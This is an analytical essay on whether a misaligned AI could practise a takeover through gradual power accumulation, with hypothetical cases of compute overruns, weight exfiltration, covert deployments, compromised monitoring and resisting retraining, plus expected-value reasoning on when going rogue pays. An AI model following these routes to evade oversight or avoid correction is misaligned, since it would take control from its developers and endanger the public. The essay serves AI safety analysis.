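# Gradual power accumulation as practice for a misaligned AI

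## The rehearsal objection and the incremental reply

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers worry that a capable misaligned AI would try to take control of the world away from people, an outcome they call AI takeover. Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that an agent that plans well will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake, because power helps with most objectives. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells Marvin Minsky's old example of an AI that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the proof.

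The rehearsal objection is one reason sceptics doubt that a takeover would work. People get good at hard things by doing them repeatedly, but an AI can't practise by repeatedly taking over the world. One reply is that the AI could gain power incrementally, through many small steps with little at stake in each, backing out of the ones that go badly and learning as it goes.

A hypothetical case illustrates both arguments. A company gives an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) a data-analysis job and a budget of 100 hours of computing time. The agent uses 103. The extra three hours are worth a few dollars, and the overrun looks like a bug. But suppose the agent has a goal of its own that more computing time would help it reach, and it took the extra hours partly to find out whether anybody checks.

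### The objection in four premises

1. Skill at a complicated task comes from practice at that task, or at something close to it.
2. Current AI systems need a great many examples or attempts before they do a task well.
3. A takeover offers no practice. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so there are no examples to copy, and there is nowhere to try it out.
4. Humans punish a failed attempt. They shut the AI down, retrain it or tighten the controls on its successors, so the AI never gets to use what it learned.

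If all of this is right, a first attempt will probably fail and there won't be a second.

The forum essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* sets out a version of the argument in order to reject it. In this version, an AI could not invent a world-changing technology and take over with it on the first try. It would need long experiments first, and people would have many opportunities to notice the experiments and stop them. This adds a dilemma that the four premises lack, in which the AI either doesn't practise and fails for lack of skill, or gives itself away by practising.

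The essay itself disputes the claim that skill needs practice. It argues that experience is useful only because it reveals how an environment works, so an agent that already knows this can derive good moves by reasoning. For example, someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe and reread the rules would immediately see that the centre square is a good opening, without playing a game. A commenter replied that no intelligence could play a particular worn pinball table at expert level from a photograph alone, because the photograph doesn't show the irregularities in the surface and the bumpers. It would have to play some games or measure the table. The essayist responded that measuring isn't practice, and that engineers could in principle get a full-size rocket right the first time after small experiments on the physics.

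An AI planning a takeover would need to know how particular security teams, managers and governments react to odd behaviour, and it's hard to see how it could learn this in any detail without provoking a few reactions. So the premise still holds in a weaker form: the AI needs some real contact with these groups, though perhaps much less than a full rehearsal. The newsletter Wyclif's Dust gives a reason to think it could still need a lot. Much expertise is tacit, and nobody knows how well tacit skill carries over from one setting to another, even from a town planner's job in Leeds to the same job in Bristol.

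The premise about needing many examples is weaker than it looks, because gathering many examples need not take long. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without learning from human games. But a computer can simulate Go exactly, and nobody has an exact simulator of a company's security staff. An AI would have to get those examples from real interactions, only as fast as they happen.

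The premise about punishment depends on how people interpret a failure. A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to a larger danger. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, another sceptical essay, argues that we should expect warning shots because an AI would need much less competence to escape and attack humanity than to win, and many AI versions would fall between those levels. But people might not respond well to a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, imagines a disaster in which a terrorist makes a devastating bioweapon with an AI's help, and AI companies respond by speeding up, arguing that they must build a better AI for pandemic defence.

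### What the incremental reply denies

Someone who makes the incremental reply can grant that skill needs practice, and that AI systems need plenty of it, but still hold that a takeover offers some opportunity to practice.

That claim rests on the one-shot premise, the assumption that an AI gets only one attempt at a takeover. Without it, a takeover could be a long series of small acquisitions, many of them similar. An agent that took three extra hours this week can try five next week, on a different job. If an engineer asks about the overrun, the agent can blame a process that restarted and go back to its budget. Either way it gets some feedback, meaning any observation from one step that helps it do the next one better. The claim about punishment still holds for large failures, but it is much weaker for small ones, because a company that finds a three-hour overrun will probably fix the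 quota and carry on.

The gradual steps matter here only if they lead to a decisive strategic advantage, the usual term for a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, written by a sceptic, describes it as a state in which humans can't prevent the AI from doing as it wishes. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, distinguishes four kinds, including one that a single AI holds alone.

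Three hours of computing is very far from a decisive strategic advantage. One plausible intermediate step is a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without the knowledge or authorisation of the organisation whose computers they use. The agent in the example would reach this step if it used its surplus hours to run a second copy of itself that nobody had asked for. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, asked in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* whether agents inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal version.

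The dispute over the one-shot premise resembles an existing one about whether humans can make very powerful AI safe without a chance to learn from disaster. In that debate, Carlsmith observes that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working in lower-stakes settings similar enough to the real one. A misaligned AI could in principle do the same by practicing on small thefts of computing time.

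Yudkowsky (2026) argues the opposite in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that a whole project allows retries because its parts do. For example, a shoe company's founders get many tries at making a good shoe but only one try at the company. Similarly, the French army in 1940 could survive losing any number of skirmishes, but it had only one try at the war.

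He is writing about humanity's chances, but the same logic applies to an AI. An AI might get a thousand tries at taking spare computing time but only one at holding off everyone who objects once they understand what it is doing. So dividing a takeover into steps, as the incremental reply does, removes the one-shot premise only if those steps teach the AI something that carries over to the part it can't retry.

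### How an AI could learn from a small step

"Learning" covers three different processes in current AI systems, and the argument changes depending on which one is at work.

Before deployment, the developer trains the model by running it through a vast number of examples and adjusting its weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. The developer chooses the examples, so a misaligned AI can't choose what it practises, but it may still learn useful component skills. A model trained to write software and find security flaws has already practised much of what our agent would need to get round a computing quota, and nobody found this suspicious because the developer had assigned the work.

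A deployed agent can adapt within a task without any change to its weights, by using the result of one action to choose the next. If the scheduling system rejects a request for ten extra hours but accepts one for three, the agent can ask for three at a time until the job ends. Unless something preserves what it learned, the agent will start the next job without knowing that the three-hour request was accepted.

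The incremental route mostly needs lessons that carry over between tasks. An agent can write notes to a file that it or another copy will read later, or it can use a memory system that the developer has built for the purpose. The developer can also retrain the model on records of earlier runs. For the AI each of these has a drawback. A person can read a note saying that nobody reviews overruns below five hours, and an AI that disguises the note makes it less useful to its other copies and more damning to anyone who works it out. Retraining is in the developer's hands, and a developer who has spotted the overruns may use it to train the habit away. (One who hasn't spotted them may reinforce it, if the jobs with overruns also got better results.)

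So a claim that an AI "learned from its attempts" is incomplete unless it specifies how the AI learned. An AI can adapt to feedback within a single long task, but this supports the incremental route only if the task lasts long enough or the lesson carries over beyond it.

### Two meanings of "reversible"

The reply leans on the idea that small steps are reversible, and this word is ambiguous in a way that favours the AI.

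A step can be called reversible because its effect can be undone or because the actor can withdraw without being identified. The three extra hours are reversible in the first sense. The agent can stop using them, and the machines go back to other work, with the company having lost a few dollars. They are not reversible in the second sense on any well-run system, because the scheduler's log records which account used them and when, and that record remains after the agent gives the hours back.

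An action can also be irreversible without exposing the agent. Suppose the agent uses its surplus to copy a confidential file to an outside server through an account that forty people share. Nobody can make the file secret again, but the agent may not be caught.

The second sense of "reversible" matters most for the AI's prospects. From here on, a reversible step is one that the AI can abandon with little harm to itself. A step logged under the AI's name may harm it long after the AI has abandoned that step, because an engineer who dismisses one overrun in March might pull up the whole year's records in November. Exposure, the accumulated chance that humans notice the activity and act on it, therefore doesn't return to zero when the AI starts keeping to its budget again.

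In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. Three stolen hours would count as a deviation at most. That rating is fair to the harm, but it leaves out what the agent learned about the company's checks, which is the worrying part if the agent is gaining power incrementally.

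### Planned accumulation and social drift

This argument is easy to confuse with others about AI risks that build up slowly. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" risk, an abrupt large-scale event, with an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI wear down economic and political systems until some trigger brings an unrecoverable collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, cyber attacks and the erosion of trust in institutions, and no single actor has to cause them all. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process, "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand more and more of the economy, culture and government to AI systems and lose influence over them, without any AI having to plan it.

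The incremental route is as slow as these scenarios, but like the decisive ones it involves an agent that plans. It differs from drift in what happens after a setback. If a court blocks one firm from replacing its managers with AI, the wider drift may slow down or move elsewhere, but it can continue without anyone learning from the ruling. If a company catches our agent at 103 hours, the agent has learned where one of the limits is and can plan its next attempt around it. The idea of rehearsal therefore makes sense only in the planned case.

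The difference also matters for detection. Drift involves no plot, and the evidence for it lies in employment figures, court rulings and other public records. A planning AI may leave notes, logs and a pattern of overruns that an investigator could in principle trace back to it. In practice, both could happen at once. If a company is already used to letting agents set their own computing budgets, a misaligned agent has several fewer steps to take, and the company will find it harder to recognise the resulting overruns as part of a plan.

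The strength of the incremental reply depends on two questions. The first is whether a long run of small gains gives an AI practice at what a takeover would require, or only makes it better at small gains. The second is whether going slowly keeps each step too minor to notice, or gives people more time and evidence to catch the AI.

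## Published scenarios in which an AI gains power step by step

Several writers have described how an AI, or a group of AIs, could gain power in stages. They were not answering the rehearsal objection, so they rarely spell out what the AI learns, but readers can infer much of it from the steps described. These scenarios are thought experiments, and their plausibility is weak evidence that anything similar will happen. They are more useful for seeing which steps an AI could abandon and where it would have to commit itself.

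### Systems that gain influence by being useful

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines an economy in which people have handed much of the work to AI systems. Developers train these systems by searching through a huge number of behaviours and keeping the ones that score well. A system seeking to expand its influence would also score well, because doing its job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

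At first the AI systems gain influence by being helpful and looking harmless. One earns money for its owner, and another gives sensible policy advice so that more people consult it. Sometimes a system misbehaves openly. An automated company might steal the money, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist when officials try to shut it down.

An AI can easily abandon the helpful steps. If its advice annoys a minister, it can give blander advice next time, and it has broken no rule. Open failures are much harder to recover from. A system that resists shutdown and loses gets no second try, which fits the rehearsal objection.

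But other systems can still benefit from that failure. Developers remove the one that misbehaved and keep the ones that looked better, so the next generation contains more systems that are good at looking safe. Christiano warns that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting influence. This answers the premise about punishment, because no individual AI has to survive its own mistake, but it covers only one skill. A system can become excellent at looking harmless without learning anything about how to run a country against its government's opposition.

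In Christiano's scenario, the point of no return comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, the systems have more to gain by disobeying their owners than by serving them. Christiano expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems go wrong in response to a local shock and others follow. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders find that an order has no effect and that they cannot fix the problem.

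It would be hard for the AI to know when to break away. A system that does so a year too early is just another failed company, and it can't test whether society would recover from a failure without causing that failure. Humans have a similar problem because, as Christiano points out, we may never get a medium-sized warning shot if we are good at stopping small failures early.

### An agent that copies itself out of the company

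*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect an AI beyond human control using open-source intelligence, the methods investigators use to draw conclusions from public information. One of its hypothetical cases follows a power-seeking agent inside a large AI company.

The agent works out that a coming evaluation may lead the company to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks, it submits legitimate-looking requests for computing time. It also uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual computing use and try to isolate the agent, several copies are already running elsewhere. The agent then buys more computing with rewards for reporting software flaws, which are paid into cryptocurrency accounts.

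The requests for computing time are the easiest part of this plan to reverse, and probably the part that teaches the agent the most. If an administrator refuses one, the agent loses almost nothing and learns a little more about which justifications work. Using stolen credentials is riskier. If the security team notices, it will change the passwords and look for the culprit, so the agent may not learn that the method fails until it can no longer use it.

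Copying the weights is the step the agent can't easily undo. It can delete an outside copy, but it probably can't delete the cloud provider's billing records or the company's record of the transfer. If the copies start running before anyone reacts, the company can no longer solve the problem by isolating the original.

Bollinger and colleagues expect that a more capable agent may learn to pace its activity and leave fewer traces. They estimate that a highly active agent could produce five million tokens (words or fragments of words) of output a day for about $75. This is a small sum, but someone would have to pay it every day unless the agent stole the computing. Instead of copying itself, an agent could also buy access to models from commercial providers under a pseudonym. This would be easier to abandon, since the agent could stop using the account, and the provider would then hold the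 evidence.

The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought this evidence would be considerably harder to spot than the theory suggests, because a rogue agent's use of the cloud looks much like legitimate automated traffic. Outsiders also cannot see many of the most revealing records, such as internal computing allocations.

An AI could fail at some parts of this plan many times without much harm. For example, an agent can submit a hundred bad reports of software flaws before one earns a reward, but it can't make that many clumsy attempts to copy its weights out of a well-guarded company. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided autonomous replication into obtaining resources, copying out the weights, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them running for long periods. The five leading models they tested in 2025 did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves,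 but they succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues judged that AI systems had still not fully demonstrated the abilities their scenario needs.

### A covert deployment inside an AI company

In August 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a path that starts inside the company and doesn't require the AI to leave it. She had just helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She thought leading agents could probably establish a lasting rogue deployment within about six months. She made that forecast only for the start of the path and called the rest plausible.

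In Cotra's account, the agents first set up their hidden deployment and then compromise the company's security and monitoring. As the company builds more capable models, the agents recruit them and try to make sure they share the group's aims. The newer models hide the deployment better and expand it. Meanwhile the company hands more and more of its work to AI, including developing the next models, until the group controls the company in practice. If governments and militaries depend on the company's systems by then, the group may be able to seize hard power.

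The agents can abandon the hidden deployment at the start by stopping the extra copies, which takes minutes. If an engineer finds the leftovers, they may look like a job that somebody forgot to close. Tampering with the monitoring is much riskier because it is hard to pass off as a bug. If it works, though, later mistakes become less dangerous, since the agents can see what the monitoring detects and perhaps remove the evidence. So the agents have to take one of their most dangerous steps fairly early, before they have had much practice.

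Recruiting newer models would also let the group carry lessons from one task to the next, because its knowledge would outlast any single agent. But a new model may report the approach if the developer has trained it well, and the group can't find out whose side the model is on without revealing something.

Humans can no longer reverse the process once the company relies on compromised systems to check other compromised systems. Cotra's earlier scenario, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, has a similar turning point. A hypothetical model called Alex mostly gives people what they want but sometimes manipulates them. Once many copies of Alex are changing the world faster than people can follow, taking full control becomes a better way to achieve most goals. Humans lose control in that scenario because technology moves so quickly,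 whereas in the 2026 scenario the agents deliberately weaken human control.

### Power that people hand over

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that an AI would not need to seize control, because people will hand it over willingly. It gives the example of two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs trade better than people, the second firm makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more money.

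Once an AI is in use, going back to working without it becomes unacceptable. If a hospital used to save a hundred lives a week and now saves two hundred with AI, removing the AI would mean a hundred more deaths a week. Each new system gets more responsibility than the last, and unplugging it would do more harm.

The essayist also doubts that people could agree to a shutdown in an emergency. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

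The AI can easily abandon any step in this scenario. It has permission, so it has nothing to hide, and if one customer takes a responsibility back, it carries on with the others. But people find it gradually harder to reverse their decisions, and they get stuck without any dramatic turning point.

Even when people grant an AI power openly, it gets some practice in holding that power against opposition. Auditors ask awkward questions, managers overrule decisions and competitors offer replacements, so the AI can find out which explanations satisfy people and which departments can't function without it. In another of Bollinger and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a defence ministry gives an AI control of military supplies. Over six months the AI drifts from what commanders intended, gives justifications that satisfy its overseers, and becomes hard to override without disrupting operations.

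An AI in that position would learn quite a lot about handling a sceptical auditor. It would learn very little about handling a ministry determined to cut it off regardless of the consequences, because the ministry never attempts this. MIRI's mechanism would give the AI even less practice, because the trading firm that checks nothing makes the most money and also gives its AI the fewest occasions to win an argument.

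Someone who agrees with MIRI could answer the rehearsal objection by arguing that the AI doesn't need practice, since it has no opposition to defeat if nobody can organise a shutdown. This reply doesn't depend on the AI being able to rehearse a fight.

But I don't think the reply fully works for any particular AI, because MIRI also observes that customers switch whenever a better system appears, and that AI is making it easier to switch.

 

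A society that cannot give up AI may still find it easy to drop any one system. If a trading firm replaces a misaligned AI with a rival developer's product, the old system loses its power unless its successor shares its aims or it can influence the choice of successor. This is true even if the firm depends on AI as much as before.

| Scenario | Main steps | What the AI could learn | What it can abandon | Where the process stops being reversible |
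|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence through usefulness | Good service, more responsibility, then a break with its owners | How to look harmless, mostly through developers' selection | Advice and services that people dislike | Society can't recover from many systems failing together |
| Escape from the company | Requests for computing, outside copies, independent income | Which requests succeed and which traces people notice | Requests and money-making attempts | Copies run outside before the company reacts |
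| Covert deployment | Hidden agents, compromised monitoring, recruitment of newer models | How the company's checks work | The first hidden copies | Compromised systems check one another |
| Power that people hand over | Better performance, wider use, dependence | How to satisfy overseers | Almost any single responsibility | Withdrawal costs more than people will accept |

### Waiting, striking or accumulating

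A misaligned AI could gain power in small steps, behave well until it is strong enough to win, or attempt a takeover at once. In a February 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith offers a framework for comparing these options. The framework applies to an AI that makes and follows plans and cares about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

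Whether such an AI goes rogue depends on how satisfied it is with behaving well, how much it wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, and how much it dislikes failing. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. She weighs the money against her current job, her scruples about lying and stealing, life on the run and the risk of arrest.

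In simplified form, going rogue is worthwhile if

*p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) > value of behaving well,

where *p* is the chance of success and the value of success already allows for the AI's scruples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that behaving well is worth 10 to the AI, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one −100. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 55 per cent.

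Suppose the agent with the 100-hour budget values its situation at 10. Using three extra hours would raise that to 11 if nobody noticed, while discovery would lead to a tighter quota and lower it to 9.5. The overrun is then worthwhile if the chance of going unnoticed is above one in three. If learning how the company reacts is worth another half point either way, even discovery leaves the agent at 10, as well off as if it had kept to the budget, so small steps are attractive. But this calculation treats each step separately, and an engineer who has already seen five overruns may respond to the sixth with something more severe than a tighter quota.

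Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover assumes an AI that could win very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to accumulate power slowly, because it hardly needs to worry about failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it has scruples about. Small steps make more sense for a weaker AI that can get away with minor gains but would probably lose an open contest. But this AI has to keep to the same plan for months or years, and if it dislikes deceiving people, it may have to tell hundreds of small lies instead of one large one.

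Waiting is risky for a weak AI, even if it looks like the safest choice. The developer may retrain the AI and change its aims, perhaps without knowing that it had any. The company may replace it with a newer model, or drop the project for reasons unrelated to the AI's behaviour. The AI may also fall behind its rivals even as it grows stronger. Carlsmith expects other companies' AIs to be gaining power at the same time, and slightly weaker AIs to be working on security and monitoring before the first superintelligent one arrives.

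These risks make behaving well less attractive to the AI. If it expects to lose its aims in the next round of training, behaving well might be worth −50 to it instead of 10. With the other invented numbers unchanged, a takeover attempt becomes worthwhile once its chance of success reaches 25 per cent. The AI might therefore attempt a takeover at odds it would reject if its aims were secure. The incentive to attempt a takeover is weaker if retraining would change the AI's aims only slightly, or if the AI can protect them during training.

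Small steps could partly resolve this dilemma. An outside copy of the weights would survive retraining, and some influence over the training process might prevent the change altogether. But an attempt to get either, if noticed, could cause the retraining that the AI is trying to avoid. An AI could also bargain openly, or earn money and influence lawfully, and for a system that people already trust, this may work better than any rogue option.

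### Whether an AI would seek power at all

The comparison so far assumes that the AI wants a lot of power. The leading arguments for this assumption rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these arguments don't show that an AI would want a lot of power.

Thorstad separates three claims that he thinks people often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve its goals, and the second is that the agent will pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that many agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

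Thorstad does not think that misalignment closes the gap either. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires AIs that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that want something else so badly that it outweighs this concern. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. But he doubts that we can learn much from such simple systems about models with a broad understanding of human values. When he gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. He also argues that theorems about power-seeking do not prove the strong claim.

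GPT-4o's answer is the weakest part of this case. It shows that the model knew the right thing to say, not that it would do the right thing in the middle of a difficult task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers reinforce AI models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, or more precisely for convincing people that they have solved them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often flagrantly. An agent trained this way could take extra computing time without wanting to control the world.

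This suggests that the best reply to Thorstad is that the incremental route requires an AI that repeatedly wants a little more power than it has, not one that wants world domination from the start. Such a desire is close to the ordinary pursuit of power that he regards as common. Carlsmith's framework implies that even a mild preference for control could be enough if the AI's position eventually became so strong that taking control was easy.

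Thorstad can still say that an AI with a reasonable concern for people would stop before that point, just as he would leave the bank alone. So the reply works only for an AI with weak concern for people. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier account of Carlsmith's framework, says developers can perhaps instil a reasonable concern for people in principle. The commenter says the usual worry is whether they will manage it the first time they build an AI that is both motivated to take over and likely to succeed.

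That worry is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why an agent would accumulate power. An agent that takes three extra hours to finish a data-analysis job has no use for them once the job is done, and no reason to save what it learned for later. To gain power step by step, the agent must want something that outlasts the job, and the arguments Thorstad reviews don't show that most AIs will.

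## Whether small steps prepare an AI for the last one

Suppose an AI wants power that outlasts its current job and spends two years getting better at taking small amounts of it. How much this practice would help it take over depends on how closely the parts of a takeover resemble those small steps.

### What an AI can practise

Some parts of the last step closely resemble the smaller ones. An AI that needs a large income can start with a small one, and it loses almost nothing if a customer refuses to pay. It can also practise gaining access to computers at any scale. An agent that learns how one company grants permissions will know much about how the next one does, because many companies buy the same software. Persuading individuals may be the easiest skill to practise, since an AI can talk to thousands of people and most of those it fails to persuade will simply end the conversation.

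But a takeover would probably also bring the AI up against people who know what it is doing. A government that believes an AI is trying to seize power can disconnect data centres, freeze bank accounts and order cloud providers to cancel every password. The AI would have to keep operating through this and make good decisions during open conflict. Small steps give it almost no practice at either, because it chooses steps that won't provoke a strong reaction and, if it chooses well, never sees one. When a company responds to a three-hour overrun by fixing a quota, the AI learns very little about what the company would do if it thought its agents were attacking the country.

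Even the skills the AI has practised may stop working once an alarm is raised. An AI that has persuaded a thousand people has learned to persuade those with no particular reason to distrust it, but now everyone has a reason. It also can't use its money if its accounts are frozen.

Some intermediate steps may teach more. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests that AIs could learn to act together through small joint activities, such as strikes at companies that employ AI workers. They might then pool money for research, make decisions by voting, and pay for police forces to protect ordinary AIs from rogue humans and AIs. These forces could grow strong enough to resist an attack by a small state. He also thinks AIs could win a civil war in a weak state and form their own state there.

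The practice most likely to carry over to a takeover is also the most likely to expose the AI. An AI that had been through a strike or a civil war would know far more about determined opposition than one that had only taken spare computing time. But it couldn't get that experience quietly, because a strike is public and a police force of AIs would worry governments long before it could resist them.

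One exception is practice that humans arrange. Goldstein recommends war games about conflict with AIs, so that people can better judge who would win. If AIs played their own side in these games, they would get some of the practice they otherwise lack.

### Before and after an AI could win

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, describe a similar problem for humans in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI can't kill everyone or resist people who want to change its goals. In the second, a superintelligent AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Developers can test safely only in the first period, but they need the results to hold in the second.

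Their example is a co-worker called Bob whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to take over, but they would then be relying on an untested theory of how the AI thinks, and its thinking may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent.

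Critics doubt that the gap is so wide. One points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so two environments can differ only in ways that don't matter. An alignment researcher objects that developers keep releasing AIs with slightly more ability and freedom, so there is no single "game day". He expects a tendency to pursue hidden goals to appear in smaller failures well before an AI could kill everyone.

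*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to the book, argues that developers can replace one extreme change of conditions with many small ones. Each generation of AIs would help to train and check a slightly more capable generation, so the labour available for oversight would grow as the AIs became more capable. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, makes the more modest point that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as they improve their models.

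Defenders of the book answer that even if progress is gradual, at some point an AI has a real option of winning, which none of the earlier tests included.

The same gap is a problem for the AI. Its small successes all come from the period when it couldn't win and few people thought it was trying to. It has to predict how a government will respond to a rebellion from how a security team responds to an odd log entry. If a change of conditions makes human safety tests unreliable, it should make the AI's rehearsals unreliable too. Likewise, critics who think humans can cross the gap in small stages should allow that an AI might do so.

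Humans and the AI face somewhat different uncertainties, though. Humans are mainly unsure what the AI wants, and Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that they won't necessarily know when the critical moment has arrived. The AI can choose its moment but is unsure whether it would win. Yudkowsky and Soares define the later period as one in which the AI would win, so their argument can't show that an AI in that period lacks the necessary skill. The gap between the earlier and later periods does help explain why the AIs in Christiano's scenario would struggle to know when to break away, since small successes are poor evidence that the later period has begun.

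Better oversight makes this harder for the AI, because what it learned about last year's monitoring may be out of date.

Practice is most likely to transfer when the decisive step of a takeover looks like ordinary work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* considers AIs that do research for their developer and could secretly train their successors to follow the AIs' own orders. The essayist finds this fairly reassuring, because such AIs would have to disobey instructions on a task much like the ones in their training, where good habits are most likely to hold. But if the AIs are already misaligned, the familiarity helps them, since they have practised training models every working day. If they succeed, people may notice too late to stop them.

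### Thinking instead of practising

The strongest reply is that a much more capable AI may need less practice. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that better thinking reduces the need for experimental results. A good thinker may realise that old observations already contain the answer. For example, some AIs have learned to control robots purely in simulation. A good thinker may also find a faster test that is just as reliable, run many quick, unreliable tests side by side, or combine several complicated tests into one.

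An AI could prepare for the parts of a takeover that it can't rehearse by studying how governments behaved during coups, blackouts and pandemics, and by trying out its plans on simulated ministers. The simulations wouldn't have to be accurate in every detail if the AI could find a plan that worked against a wide range of reactions.

Each of these substitutes has limits. A cabinet in a crisis is at least as hard to simulate as a company's security staff. An AI can test a thousand persuasive messages on a thousand people, but only a few governments have the power to stop it, and every test on one of them makes the AI more likely to be detected.

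History may not be a good guide either. Goldstein lists several reasons why it would be hard to predict who would win a war between AIs and humans. The two sides might fight over information and networks instead of territory. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI, and an AI might make decisions far faster than any human commander. There are also no past wars of this kind to learn from. He uses these points to explain why the two sides might disagree about the odds, but most of them would also make it hard for the AI to estimate its own chances.

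It is therefore unclear how much practice an AI could replace with thinking. According to a Lawfare review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The reply also weakens the case for the incremental route, because an AI that could work out a whole takeover by thinking wouldn't need to steal computing time to learn how companies react. Small steps are most useful as practice to an AI of middling ability, which can learn a lot from limited experience but still needs that experience.

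### How far ahead an AI can plan

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that even a very capable AI would be much better than people at long-term strategy. They expect AIs to overtake humans in many technical fields, including hacking. But they argue that uncertainty grows the further ahead one predicts, until a sophisticated forecast does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Weather models, for example, are very useful a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks after that.

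Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are similar, so an AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. As evidence, they cite the Swedish army's entrance examinations, in which men who went into engineering, law or medicine tended to score higher on cognitive tests than those who became chief executives or politicians. They also observe that many leaders have succeeded in one organisation and failed in another that looked much the same.

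They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm that AIs run entirely, so the humans in their comparison have AI help. In a struggle for control, people would likewise have AIs that write secure software and do other short tasks whose results people can check.

This partly supports the rehearsal objection, because an AI that can't plan the whole route to power in advance has to learn along the way. Barak and Edelman also explain why learning over a long route is hard. Suppose an AI learns only from the final result of a sequence of actions, and each action has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will get through 10 actions about 60 per cent of the time, but through 100 actions only about 0.6 per cent of the time. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do with a company or a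 country.

Small steps avoid part of this problem. The AI can continue after a request for computing time is refused, and it gets feedback on each request without waiting years for the final outcome. But this feedback is only about individual requests, and the AI learns only at the end whether they add up to a position from which it could win.

The argument against elaborate planning is also a weaker argument against takeover than it seems. A commenter argues that gathering resources isn't chaotic in the way weather is, since economic growth and technological progress have continued over long periods. Barak and Edelman reply that a simple rule captures most of the predictable part, which leaves little for a brilliant planner to add. That may be right, but an AI could follow a simple rule such as "keep acquiring resources" without being a brilliant planner. It could then rely on short-term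 skills such as hacking, where Barak and Edelman agree it might have a large advantage.

Humans with AI helpers may also fall behind eventually. Barak and Edelman themselves mention that teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended after AlphaZero, presumably because the humans had nothing left to contribute.

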